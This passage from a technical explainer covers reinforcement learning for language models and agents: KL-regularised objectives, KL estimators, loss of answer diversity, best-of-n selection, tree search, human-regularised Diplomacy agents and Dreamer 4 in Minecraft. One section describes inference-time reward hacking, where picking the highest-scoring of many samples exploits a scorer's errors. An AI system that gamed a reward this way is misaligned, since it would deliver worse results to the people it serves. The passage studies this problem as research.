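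DPO needs no reward network or new samples, which made it much simpler than PPO. But people may not choose between answers the way its formula assumes, and the recorded answers may differ from what the model now writes. Its loss depends only on the difference within each pair, so both answers can become less likely while probability moves to answers that nobody compared.

KL-Regularized Policy Optimization (KLPO), which Zhang proposed in September 2026, deals with delays in training agents. Their tasks can take minutes, so by the time a result arrives, the model in training has already changed. KLPO measures the log-ratio from μ, the version of the model that produced the result, and minimises the square of

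β log (π(y) / μ(y)) − r(y) + c

The constant c replaces β log Z. The best-fitting value is the mean reward under μ plus β KL(μ ‖ π).

At the junction, suppose β = 1 and μ is the drivers' policy. When training starts, π equals μ and c is 1.3. The residuals are 0.3 for routes A and C and −0.7 for B. These are the advantages with the signs reversed, so the first update matches a policy gradient. The residuals reach zero at the optimal policy, which chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.396, 0.538 and 0.066. By then c has risen to 1.416. The ratio π/μ enters only through its logarithm, so it doesn't need clipping.

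Zhang also derives a token-level version that uses one answer per prompt and no value model. It needs the KL divergence at each token, which can be estimated without bias by sampling a few extra tokens from μ. Approximations that need less compute introduce bias, as do errors in the recorded probabilities. Since μ changes during training, the KL term limits each step but does not keep the final model close to the pretrained one. Zhang leaves large-scale experiments to future work, so it is unknown how well KLPO trains a large model.

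### Estimating the KL term, or leaving it out

The KL divergence from the base policy is also a sum over all possible answers, so training has to estimate it. With u = π₀(token) / π(token), the two common estimators are

K1 = −log u

K3 = u − 1 − log u

Suppose the model gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, while the base policy gives them 0.25 and 0.75. K1 is 0.69 for the first token and −0.41 for the second. K3 is 0.19 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Both average 0.14 nats, which is the true divergence, but K3 varies less and is never negative.

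An unbiased estimate of the divergence can still give a biased gradient. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) took several estimators of the divergence and compared subtracting each one from the reward with adding it to the loss.

| Estimator and position | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | unbiased | stable |
| K1 in the loss | zero on average | often unstable |
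| K3 in the reward | biased | partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss, as in GRPO | biased | stable |

Putting K1 in the loss only adds noise, because probabilities always sum to one and so the increases and decreases it produces cancel on average. K3 works in the loss, but it follows the gradient of the swapped divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), at each token. GRPO as usually implemented therefore does not optimise its stated objective.

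Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. With β = 0.05, Qwen scored 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions, in relative terms, when K1 was in the reward than when K3 was in the loss. For Llama, the relative gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. Lower values of β gave better results, which helps explain why some developers set β to zero.

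DAPO leaves out the KL term, so the base model does not have to run during training. Its reward comes from an automatic check, which, unlike a learned reward, does not depend on the text staying close to what human judges saw. Huang and colleagues tested whether restoring the term would help. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition was about to fall, then continued with a penalty for moving away from that checkpoint. Values of β up to 0.1 only delayed the decline. A value of 1 prevented it, but the model then stopped improving.

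Their own remedy adds one correct answer from the reference model to every group. The tests covered only this late stage of training, so they do not show that a KL term is useless when applied from the start of training. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, a KL term stabilised training on answers from outdated versions of the model. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, 2026) reports gains of up to 6 percentage points over DAPO with a corrected KL objective, but the recipe also changed the clipping.

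### More accurate, less varied

A model can become more accurate on average while solving fewer different problems. The usual measure of how many problems a model can solve is pass@k, the share for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 10% of attempts, so its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@64 is 99.9%. If training raises the success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@64 falls to 50%.

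Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* when they compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each (small k), but the base models solved more when given many (large k). On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 steadily fell.

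Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. Sampling more randomly from the trained model did not close its gap with the base model. Six training algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results. Although a KL term is meant to preserve the base model's behaviour, adding one with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

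*What Broke & Why* (2026) later found a weaker version of the same pattern. Training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop is equivalent to one problem in 30, so it is weak evidence on its own.

### Why variety falls

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the objective is the cause. They start from the same odds formula as at the junction, which multiplies the base policy's odds by exp((r₁ − r₂) / β). With β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as an alternative with the same probability under the base policy. When two correct answers earn equal rewards, the factor is 1, so changing β cannot make a rare one as likely as a common one.

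This argument is convincing for continuous scores but weaker for pass-or-fail rewards, because preserving a ratio does not reduce variety among the correct answers. The optimal policy's pass rate on each problem is also never below the base policy's, so its pass@k cannot be lower for any k. The drops in pass@k that Yue and colleagues measured must therefore come from training that does not reach the optimum, or from poor generalisation to new problems.

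In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the standard runs ended with the model giving a single answer, usually the 1 that the base model already favoured. Unless the base model's odds were already extreme, training had made them much more lopsided.

Their correction, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all good answers become equally likely at the optimum. From the answers in a batch that score at least a threshold, it picks the one that the base policy finds most likely, z, as an anchor. Every answer above the threshold then gets the reward

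r(z) + β log (π₀(z) / π₀(y))

If three correct answers have base probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and β = 0.1, their rewards become 1.079, 1 and 1.020, and the optimal policy gives each the same probability. Small bonuses are enough because β is small.

On the task with 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often. On open-ended chat requests, MARA scored 1.45 or 1.60, depending on the form of the KL term, and GRPO scored 1.32. These scores came from a reward model that MARA had not trained on. MARA also gave more distinct kinds of answer, but it did not improve on a measure of variety in meaning. In two drug design tasks, it found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than a standard method, although some of these gains were smaller than the variation between runs.

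Among answers that pass the check, MARA gives the largest bonus to those to which the base policy assigns the lowest probability. This is useful for rare but valid solutions, but it would equally favour a strange answer that passed by mistake.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes mode collapse to the path that training takes. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 40% and 10%, and the rest of the answers are wrong. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5. The network converts a score for each answer into a probability, and a policy gradient raises each score at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage. The rates for the two correct answers are 0.20 and 0.05, so the ratio of their probabilities grows even though both are equally good. The effect weakens as accuracy approaches 100% and the advantages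 shrink.

Chance can reduce variety even then. Wang, Shen and colleagues found that variety kept falling after training accuracy had reached 100%. A model that trains on its own correct answers can drift towards one of them, as the refitted route forecast drifted towards a single route.

IPS-GRPO implements the paper's remedy of dividing rewards by probabilities, estimating each outcome's probability from its frequency in the group. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct, but three give one solution and the fourth gives another. GRPO would give all of them an advantage of zero. Dividing by frequency makes the rewards 1.33 for the three and 4 for the fourth, so the advantages become −0.58 and +1.73. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, IPS-GRPO covered all four, while GRPO concentrated on one. The method needs a rule for when two answers count as the same outcome.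 A rule that compares only final answers does not encourage variety in the reasoning behind them.

Other researchers blame the direction of the KL divergence. The usual direction, KL(π ‖ π₀), adds no separate penalty for losing a type of answer that the base policy produced, while KL(π₀ ‖ π) does. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, 2026) uses KL(π₀ ‖ π) and related measures, and reports improvements in both pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics and database queries. *Beyond Mode Collapse* also blames the usual direction.

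GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the direction of the KL divergence matters less than people assume when the network is flexible enough to reach the optimum. They also show that adding KL(π₀ ‖ π) to a reward objective is not equivalent to minimising the swapped divergence from a fixed target. Li's results may still be real, since a penalty for forgetting the base policy's answers can help a network that never reaches the optimum.

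### New abilities or better selection?

Yue and colleagues concluded that current reward training selects among abilities the base model already has. Given enough attempts, the base model could solve nearly every 2024 AIME problem that the trained model solved. By contrast, training on a stronger model's outputs raised the whole pass@k curve, which shows the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts.

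Factual recall shows a similar pattern. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reward training made the model much more likely to produce a correct answer when given up to 64 attempts, but the gap between the trained and untrained models narrowed as attempts increased towards 256. This suggests that training helps the model recall facts it had stored but rarely produced.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, any method that scores only final answers may need exponentially many scores to improve much on the base model. In its simulations, answers that started with almost no probability stayed that unlikely when only final answers earned rewards, but became more likely when each step earned one.

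*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a consistent result with a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, which initially produced a target solution about 0.5% of the time. Training failed when only the complete solution earned a reward, but rewards for intermediate steps raised the rate to nearly 50%. Someone had to know the correct steps to reward them, so part of the new ability came from outside the model. At 0.5% per attempt, the original model would have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, so by the measure Yue and colleagues used, it could probably already do the task.

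In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found problems near the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then ran GRPO. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. This is good evidence that training can extend what a model can solve, but the worked solutions make it hard to attribute the gain to the reward alone.

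In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied GRPO to checkpoints saved along the way. Direct reward training raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on grade-school mathematics. When they first fine-tuned the model on example solutions, reward training raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. Whether reward training narrows the range of problems a model can solve may therefore depend on the training that comes before it. However, their tests stopped at 32 attempts, and the base models that Yue and colleagues studied sometimes outperformed the reward-trained ones only after many more.

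The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from tasks with many steps. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent trained to search for information. The agent's best score in two attempts exceeded its base model's best in 16. Sixteen attempts is a limited test of what the base model can do, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all 16 in 85% of cases.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, studied where the gains from this training come from. Their trained agents beat the base models at every number of attempts tested, on tasks that included programming and database queries. But when both models faced the same situation, the trained model chose the better next step in only 47% of cases in programming and 43% in a grid-navigation game. After a deliberately inserted error, the trained model chose better in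 about two thirds of cases, and it finished the programming task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the base model.

The trained agents had mainly become better at recovering from mistakes, which takes extra turns. When few turns were allowed, their lead shrank or reversed. Most of their individual actions were still plausible under the base policy, but small improvements at each step compound over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 20-step task in 1% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in 36%.

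Much of the dispute therefore depends on what counts as a new ability. Language models give almost every answer some probability, so in principle reward training always selects among answers the model could already give. But an answer that the base model would produce once in a billion attempts is, in practice, new to anyone using it. Training on pass-or-fail rewards rarely reaches such an answer in one step, but it may get there through partial successes. The studies that found only selection mostly used single-turn problems and models of at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training would change the result.

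### Reward during pretraining

Reward training normally starts after a model has learned to predict text. Two methods from 2025 use rewards while the model is still learning to predict text, by having it write out reasoning before it predicts the next token. In Reinforcement Pre-Training, from Microsoft researchers, the reward is 1 if the prediction matches the actual text. In RLP, from Nvidia researchers, the reward is how much the reasoning raises the log probability of the actual next token. If reasoning raises the token's probability from 10% to 40%, the reward is log 4, or 1.39 nats.

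These rewards measure how well the model predicts text, so they do not indicate which actions people would prefer. The model chooses its reasoning, but someone else wrote the text it predicts, so it cannot make its forecast come true by choosing an easy continuation. Ordinary text can also supply far more training examples than a collection of problems with checkable answers.

Bansal and colleagues instead used ordinary verifiable rewards, but much earlier in training than usual. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, GRPO raised their model's pass@1 on grade-school problems from about 2% to 18%. Some runs on early checkpoints failed to improve, and the reported figure excludes them. By 10 billion tokens, training directly on rewards matched the usual method of training on example solutions first and then on rewards.

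Direct reward training was less effective on harder competition problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to the pretraining data increased the gain from rewards much more than making the model four times larger. Fine-tuning on example solutions lowered scores on general tasks by 4 to 8 points, while reward training left them almost unchanged. When each problem had one example solution, Bansal and colleagues got their best pass@32 by averaging the gradients of the prediction and reward objectives at every step.

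## Scoring predicted options at the moment of choice

Reward training builds a preference into the network's weights. A program can instead leave the weights unchanged, sample several options from the predictor and use the reward only to choose among them. The simplest version is best-of-n, which draws n options from the base policy, scores each one and keeps the highest-scoring one.

### Best-of-n at the junction

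Suppose the robot draws n routes from the drivers' 60/30/10 split and scores each by its route's mean payment. It takes B unless all n draws miss it, so the probability of B is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. If no draw is B, A and C tie, and the robot picks one of its draws at random. With four draws, it takes A, B and C with probabilities 0.206, 0.760 and 0.034, which match the reward-weighted distribution for β = 0.5 to three decimals.

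Now suppose the scorer has no averages. For each draw, the world model simulates one trip, and the robot takes the route whose simulated trip paid most. The real trip has its own random outcome, so the real customer may not be generous even if the simulated one was.

| Draws | Mean payment, scorer knows the averages | Winning simulated payment, on average | Mean payment received after one simulation per draw |
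|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 1.76 | 2.02 | 1.71 |
| 8 | 1.94 | 2.40 | 1.81 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 4.60 | 1.13 |

With one simulation per draw, the robot earns the most with eight draws. With more draws, a lucky simulated trip along C scores highest more often, and from 60 draws onwards the robot earns less than the drivers' 1.3. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

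The robot does better if the world model simulates 24 trips for every draw and the robot compares the averages. It then earns 1.88 at 100 draws, but this takes 2,400 simulations. With only three routes, scoring each route once would take far less computation. Best-of-n is useful when there are too many options to list.

### How far the choice moves from the base policy

Best-of-n has no explicit KL penalty, but n limits the divergence. Suppose no two answers tie and each is very unlikely. Let u be the share of the base policy's answers that score below a given answer. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n uⁿ⁻¹, and the average logarithm of that density is

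KL(best-of-n ‖ π₀) = log n − (n − 1)/n

Many papers have treated this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is only an upper bound. At the junction, where the scorer knows the averages, the true divergence with four draws is 0.45 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. With 100 draws the formula gives 3.62, but the true divergence has levelled off at 1.20, the divergence of "always B".

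The divergence grows slowly with n. With a thousand draws it is at most 5.9 nats, and it would take about 60,000 draws to reach the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues set as a target for cheerful text. Still, Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-n won more comparisons than KL-regularised reinforcement learning at the same divergence. They also describe a blockwise version that picks the best continuation one piece at a time and generally reaches similar trade-offs with a tenth as many draws.

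Other variants make the choice partly random. Soft best-of-n picks among the n draws with probabilities proportional to exp(r / β). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses a bound to show that this method approaches the reward-weighted distribution as n grows. *ExpBoN* (2026) adds random noise to the scores before choosing the highest. If the noise has the same scale as the full range of rewards, the divergence stays below 0.5 nats however many answers the program draws.

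### When more draws hurt

A scorer can be wrong even when luck plays no part. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with true rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most

C / n + ε √n

Here ε is the scorer's root-mean-square error on the base policy's answers, and C measures how rarely the base policy produces the answers that the comparison policy would give. As the number of draws increases, the first term falls because the draws are more likely to include a good answer, while the second term rises.

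The second term rises because a larger group of answers is more likely to include one that the scorer badly overrates. For example, a scorer with a typical error of 0.01 might be right except on one answer in 10,000, which it wrongly gives the top score. About 0.1% of groups of ten contain such an answer, compared with 63% of groups of 10,000, where it can beat every good answer.

Even with the best n, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks only as ε to the power 2/3, and Huang and colleagues construct cases where best-of-n does no better. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with one based on the squared change in each answer's probability. The optimal policy is then

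π(y) = π₀(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ) / β)

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. At the junction with β = 1, λ is 0.3 and the probabilities are 0.42, 0.51 and 0.07. An answer's weight now grows in proportion to its score instead of exponentially, which limits the damage from a rare answer with a badly inflated score. Sampling is also cheaper. With β = 0.1 and rewards up to 1, the method needs on the order of 10 draws, while simple rejection sampling from the reward-weighted distribution can need about 22,000.

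Both methods were tested on grade-school mathematics with the small language model Phi-3-Mini and four learned scorers. The figures are relative changes in accuracy compared with a single draw.

| Scorer, with parameters | Best of 8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

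A better scorer mattered much more than a better selection rule. The comparison also gives the new method an advantage, because Huang and colleagues tuned β but left n at 8,192.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute the measure of success. People usually judge chatbot answers by comparing pairs, so Sriraman and Block measure how often the chosen answer beats one from the base policy. They also measure the scorer's errors by comparing pairs. By this standard, best-of-n is optimal when n is chosen well, but it still gets worse when n is too large. They propose a variant that provably avoids this problem.

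Choosing n is easier if the true reward has only one peak. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under conditions that cover best-of-n, the true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. In a test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, they made the scorer misleading only for the 5% of answers with the highest scores. From about 50 draws onwards, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. Tuning the temperature requires a sample of true scores, which a company may be able to get from a slower, more expensive judge.

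### Model-predictive control

A robot that acts over many steps has to compare plans. Model-predictive control does this in a loop:

1. Propose many sequences of actions for the next few steps.
2. Use the world model to predict what each sequence would lead to.
3. Add up the predicted rewards.
4. Carry out only the first action of the best sequence, observe the result and start again.

Replanning limits the harm from prediction errors because each new plan starts from a real observation. The number of steps in the plan, called the horizon, can change which action the planner chooses. In the depot and market example, a planner that looks one step ahead takes the nearby job for a reward of 1, while one that looks two steps ahead drives to the market, where the right road gives a reward of 4.

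Planning over long horizons takes a lot of computation. With 8 possible actions and 10 steps, there are over a billion sequences, so planners score only a sample of them. The cross-entropy method draws sequences at random, keeps the best few, fits a new sampling distribution to them and repeats. Another method, MPPI, averages the sampled sequences with weights proportional to exp(return / β).

A learned value function can also estimate the reward beyond the planning horizon. If the planner adds an estimated value of 4 for reaching the market, it only needs to look one step ahead. TD-MPC2, a 2024 system, combines short MPPI plans with such a value estimate and uses a learned policy to suggest action sequences.

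Two earlier systems used a single generative model as both predictor and planner. Trajectory Transformer, from 2021, treated situations, actions and rewards as one sequence of tokens. It extended several partial sequences at a time and kept those with the highest predicted return, whereas a text generator would keep the most probable ones. Diffuser, from 2022, was a diffusion model that generated a whole trajectory at once. At each denoising step, it shifted the trajectory slightly toward a higher predicted return.

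Both are now mainly of historical interest. In both, the model generates the outcomes along with the actions, so selecting for high return can also select lucky outcomes, as exact conditioning did at the junction. The ordinary planning loop avoids this problem if it averages several predicted outcomes for each action sequence.

### Tree search guided by a base policy

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the present situation and follows promising actions until it reaches a situation not yet in the tree. A value network scores the new situation, and the program updates the average value of every action along the path.

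AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, chooses the action to follow at each situation by the largest value of

Q(s, a) + c π₀(a | s) √N / (1 + n(s, a))

N is the number of simulations that have chosen an action in s, n(s, a) is the number that chose a, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for actions that are likely under the base policy and that the search has rarely tried. When the simulations are finished, AlphaZero plays each move with probability proportional to the number of simulations that chose it.

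AlphaZero's designers wrote this rule by hand. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, show that the visit shares approximate the policy that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − β_N KL(π₀ ‖ π), where β_N = c √N / (N + number of actions)

This is the familiar objective with the two arguments of the KL divergence swapped. Setting the derivatives equal gives Q(a) + β_N π₀(a) / π(a) = α for every action, where α is a constant. Replacing π(a) with the action's share of visits, counting one extra visit per action, makes the left side exactly AlphaZero's selection score. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the optimum as the policy that makes all the scores equal. Each simulation adds a visit to the action with the highest score, which lowers that action's bonus and brings the scores closer together.

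The weight β_N shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the base policy has less influence in a longer search. At the junction, with correct action values and c = 1, the optimal share of B is 84% after 10 simulations, 93% after 100 and 98% after 1,000. If the action values stay fixed, the visit shares differ from these optima by at most 15 percentage points after 10 simulations and 2 after 100. Grill and colleagues therefore compute the optimum directly instead of relying on visit counts, and report the clearest gains over AlphaZero with few simulations.

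### Strong moves that people would make

In chess, the base policy supplies good candidate moves, and a strong enough search can override it. In a game that requires cooperation, staying close to human play is also valuable, because even an excellent plan fails if the other players do not understand it.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, first tested search in chess and Go, using networks that had learned to imitate people. Adding 50 simulations per move raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated about 1900, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals. Strong players plan ahead, so a model that also plans probably describes them better. With the same kind of search, the network won more than 85% of games against the network alone. When c was too small, the search departed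 from human habits and predicted chess moves less accurately than the network alone.

They then turned to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets at the same time and can support each other's attacks. Ordinary tree search does not work when players move simultaneously. Their method, piKL, takes up to 30 likely moves for each player from a model of human play and scores combinations of them with a value network. It then repeatedly adjusts every player's policy towards the reward-weighted distribution, where a move's reward is its average score against the other players' recent policies. The rewards change as piKL adjusts those policies.

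With β = 0.1, piKL predicted human moves about as accurately as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much when playing against six copies of that model. With β = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without the penalty and predicted human moves about 6% more accurately. In games among a mixed pool of eight agents, where an average player would score 14.3%, piKL scored 32.9%, unpenalised search 31.3% and the imitation model 7.9%. Most of the gain in strength therefore came from search, and the penalty made the play much more human without lowering the score.

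*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended piKL in an agent called Diplodocus. Its search draws β at random for each player, since some people follow convention more closely than others. Diplodocus plays with a low β itself, so it can choose a stronger reply while still predicting that the others will behave like people. Unlike plain piKL, it also improved its networks through self-play.

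Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament without written negotiation. Each game had one AI agent and six people, all anonymous. The 62 people ranged from beginners to experts. The two versions had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third on a chess-style rating. An earlier agent, DORA, had learned entirely through self-play and was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the seven-player version, it did well only with copies of itself, and it predicted just 29.1% of human moves.

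### Searching with values learned from real data

A robot seldom has an exact simulator, so its search depends on a learned world model. *Q-Learning with World Models* (Dong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) introduces QWM, a method that trains its policy and action values only on real experience and uses the world model only to compare actions before the robot moves.

The policy proposes several actions, the world model predicts the next situation after each, and the policy proposes further actions from there. The search score of a first action is

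½ Q(s, a) + ½ [predicted reward + λ × value of the predicted next situation]

The next situation's value comes from the same kind of average, calculated one level down. Only the second part of the average uses the world model's predictions. A small λ, about 0.2 in the best runs, gives little weight to distant, less reliable predictions. If each situation has 8 proposed actions and each action has 8 predicted results, the full tree has 4,096 situations after two levels and nearly 17 million after four, so QWM extends only the most promising paths.

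Dong and colleagues tested QWM on simulated robot arms with a reward only for finishing the task. QWM learned faster than the two methods it builds on, EXPO and RLPD, with an especially large gain on Tool Hang, where the arm assembles a stand and hangs a tool on it. TD-MPC2 and another planner, EfficientZero V2, succeeded only at lifting an object within the reported training time. The paper plots these results without giving percentages, so the direction of the gains is clearer than their size.

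Search helped most when the robot used it during both data collection and final testing. Searching during data collection also improves the data used to learn the action values. On five tasks with camera images, the robot searched only during data collection because of the computation required, but QWM still outperformed EXPO overall.

Searching two levels deep generally worked best in the comparison of depths, although the listed settings use four. Very large numbers of candidate actions sometimes reduced performance, probably because they made it more likely that an action was chosen due to errors in the world model and the values, as extra draws did at the junction.

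QWM's listed settings also score an action by the highest value among its 8 predicted results, not the average. This is harmless in the tasks without cameras, because the world model is deterministic and all 8 predictions are the same. In a world with chance events, taking the highest value would favour gambles. For example, eight simulated trips along C include at least one payment of 5 in 83% of cases.

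### The cost of search and the cost of training

Search uses extra compute on every decision, while training uses a large amount once. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra answers for each request, so about 133,000 requests would produce as many extra answers as the two million training episodes that Ziegler and colleagues used. Training also has to compute weight updates, so the true break-even point is somewhat higher, but a popular chatbot would pass it quickly.

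Search takes less computation than training a policy when decisions are rare or the reward changes often. If the payments at the junction became tolls, a robot that scores routes as it goes could switch at once, while a reward-trained policy would need retraining. Search can also delay the choice. A chatbot can generate 16 answers in parallel, but a tree search has to finish one level before starting the next, and Dong and colleagues warn that QWM may be too slow where a robot must react quickly. QWM also needs a world model, which for the camera tasks meant fine-tuning a 5-billion-parameter video generator on eight processors.

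Developers can also use search to produce training data. As Beirami and colleagues note, Meta fine-tuned its Llama 2 language model on outputs chosen by best-of-n, so that a single output from the new model would be more like the best of several from the old one. AlphaZero repeats this process throughout training. Its network learns to predict the share of visits each move received during search, and later searches use the improved network.

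## Training a policy inside a learned world model

A planner runs the world model at every decision, whereas imagination training uses it in advance. The policy practises on episodes that the model generates, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy as if those episodes were real. The robot at the junction could take thousands of simulated trips before its first real one, then choose routes without further simulation. The idea goes back to Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed around 1990, and is most attractive where real practice is slow or dangerous.

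### Dreamer 4

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent that learned to play the video game Minecraft this way. Its goal was to obtain a diamond, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the real game during training. The recordings included the screen images, the actions and a log of events such as crafting a tool.

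Phase one trains a video predictor with 2 billion parameters. One part, the tokenizer, compresses each frame into a list of numbers, z. Its loss is the squared error of the reconstructed image plus 0.2 times a measure of visible difference. The other part, the dynamics model, predicts each frame's z from earlier frames and actions. It works like a diffusion model, so during training it receives z mixed with noise and has to recover the clean version, ẑ:

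input: (1 − τ) × noise + τ × z

loss: (0.9τ + 0.1) × ‖ẑ − z‖²

τ varies from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise), and the weight favours cleaner inputs, which give the model more to learn from. For larger denoising steps, the target is instead the result of two steps of half the size. The trained model can then generate a frame in 4 passes, while typical diffusion models need 64 or more, and it runs at the speed of the game on a single processor.

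Phase two adds small output networks, called heads, that predict the players' actions and the rewards:

loss = −Σ log p(aₜ₊ₙ | hₜ) − Σ log p(rₜ₊ₙ | hₜ)

The sums run from n = 0 to 8, and hₜ is the network's summary of the history and the current task. There are 20 tasks, such as "mine iron ore", and the reward is 1 when the recorded event for the task occurs. The first sum is a behaviour cloning loss, which trains the action head as a base policy. Training still uses the video loss alongside these two sums.

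The heads receive the task, but the dynamics model does not. The task tokens can attend to all other tokens, but no other tokens can attend to them. If the dynamics model had access to the task, it might learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is "mine a diamond", whatever the player does, and the policy would get imagined diamonds without digging for them. Hafner and colleagues call this causal confusion, and it resembles the mistake of the robot that treated its own route as evidence about the parcel.

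The choice of footage raises a similar problem, because a video model trained mostly on successful play would predict success too often. Half of the training sequences show players completing a task, and the action head learns only from these. The video loss applies only to the other half, which is sampled uniformly from all the recordings. In the junction example, selecting trips by their reward made route C look too reliable for the same reason.

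Phase three improves the policy on imagined episodes, each starting from a recorded situation. The policy head picks actions, the dynamics model generates the frames, and the reward head predicts their rewards. Training updates only the policy head and a new value head. The value head is trained to minimise −Σ log p(Rₜ | sₜ), where the target Rₜ is the predicted reward plus 0.997 times a mixture of the head's value estimate and the next step's target. At 20 actions per second, the discount of 0.997 halves a reward's weight every 231 steps, or about 12 seconds.

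The policy loss divides the imagined steps into those with an advantage of at least zero and those with a negative advantage:

loss = −0.5 × (mean of log π(a | s) over the first group) + 0.5 × (mean of log π(a | s) over the second group) + 0.3 × (mean of KL(π ‖ π₀))

π₀ is a frozen copy of the policy head from phase two, and 0.3 is the weight on staying close to it. The loss uses only the sign of each advantage, so tasks with large rewards cannot drown out the others. It also means that the result is not the reward-weighted distribution. If route C paid 20 with probability 0.2, it would have the highest mean payment, but four trips out of five would still have a negative advantage. The first updates would therefore lower the probability of C and raise that of B. This matters less in Minecraft, where each task either succeeds or fails.

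### Results in Minecraft

The table shows the percentage of 1,000 one-hour games that reached each milestone. VPT is an OpenAI agent from 2022 that learned to imitate 270,000 hours of online gameplay videos. Gemma 3 is a Google model pretrained on text and images. Hafner and colleagues fine-tuned it to imitate the players.

| Milestone | VPT | Imitation from scratch | Gemma 3 | Dreamer 4 before phase three | Dreamer 4 |
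|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stick | 52.6 | 95.0 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0 | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

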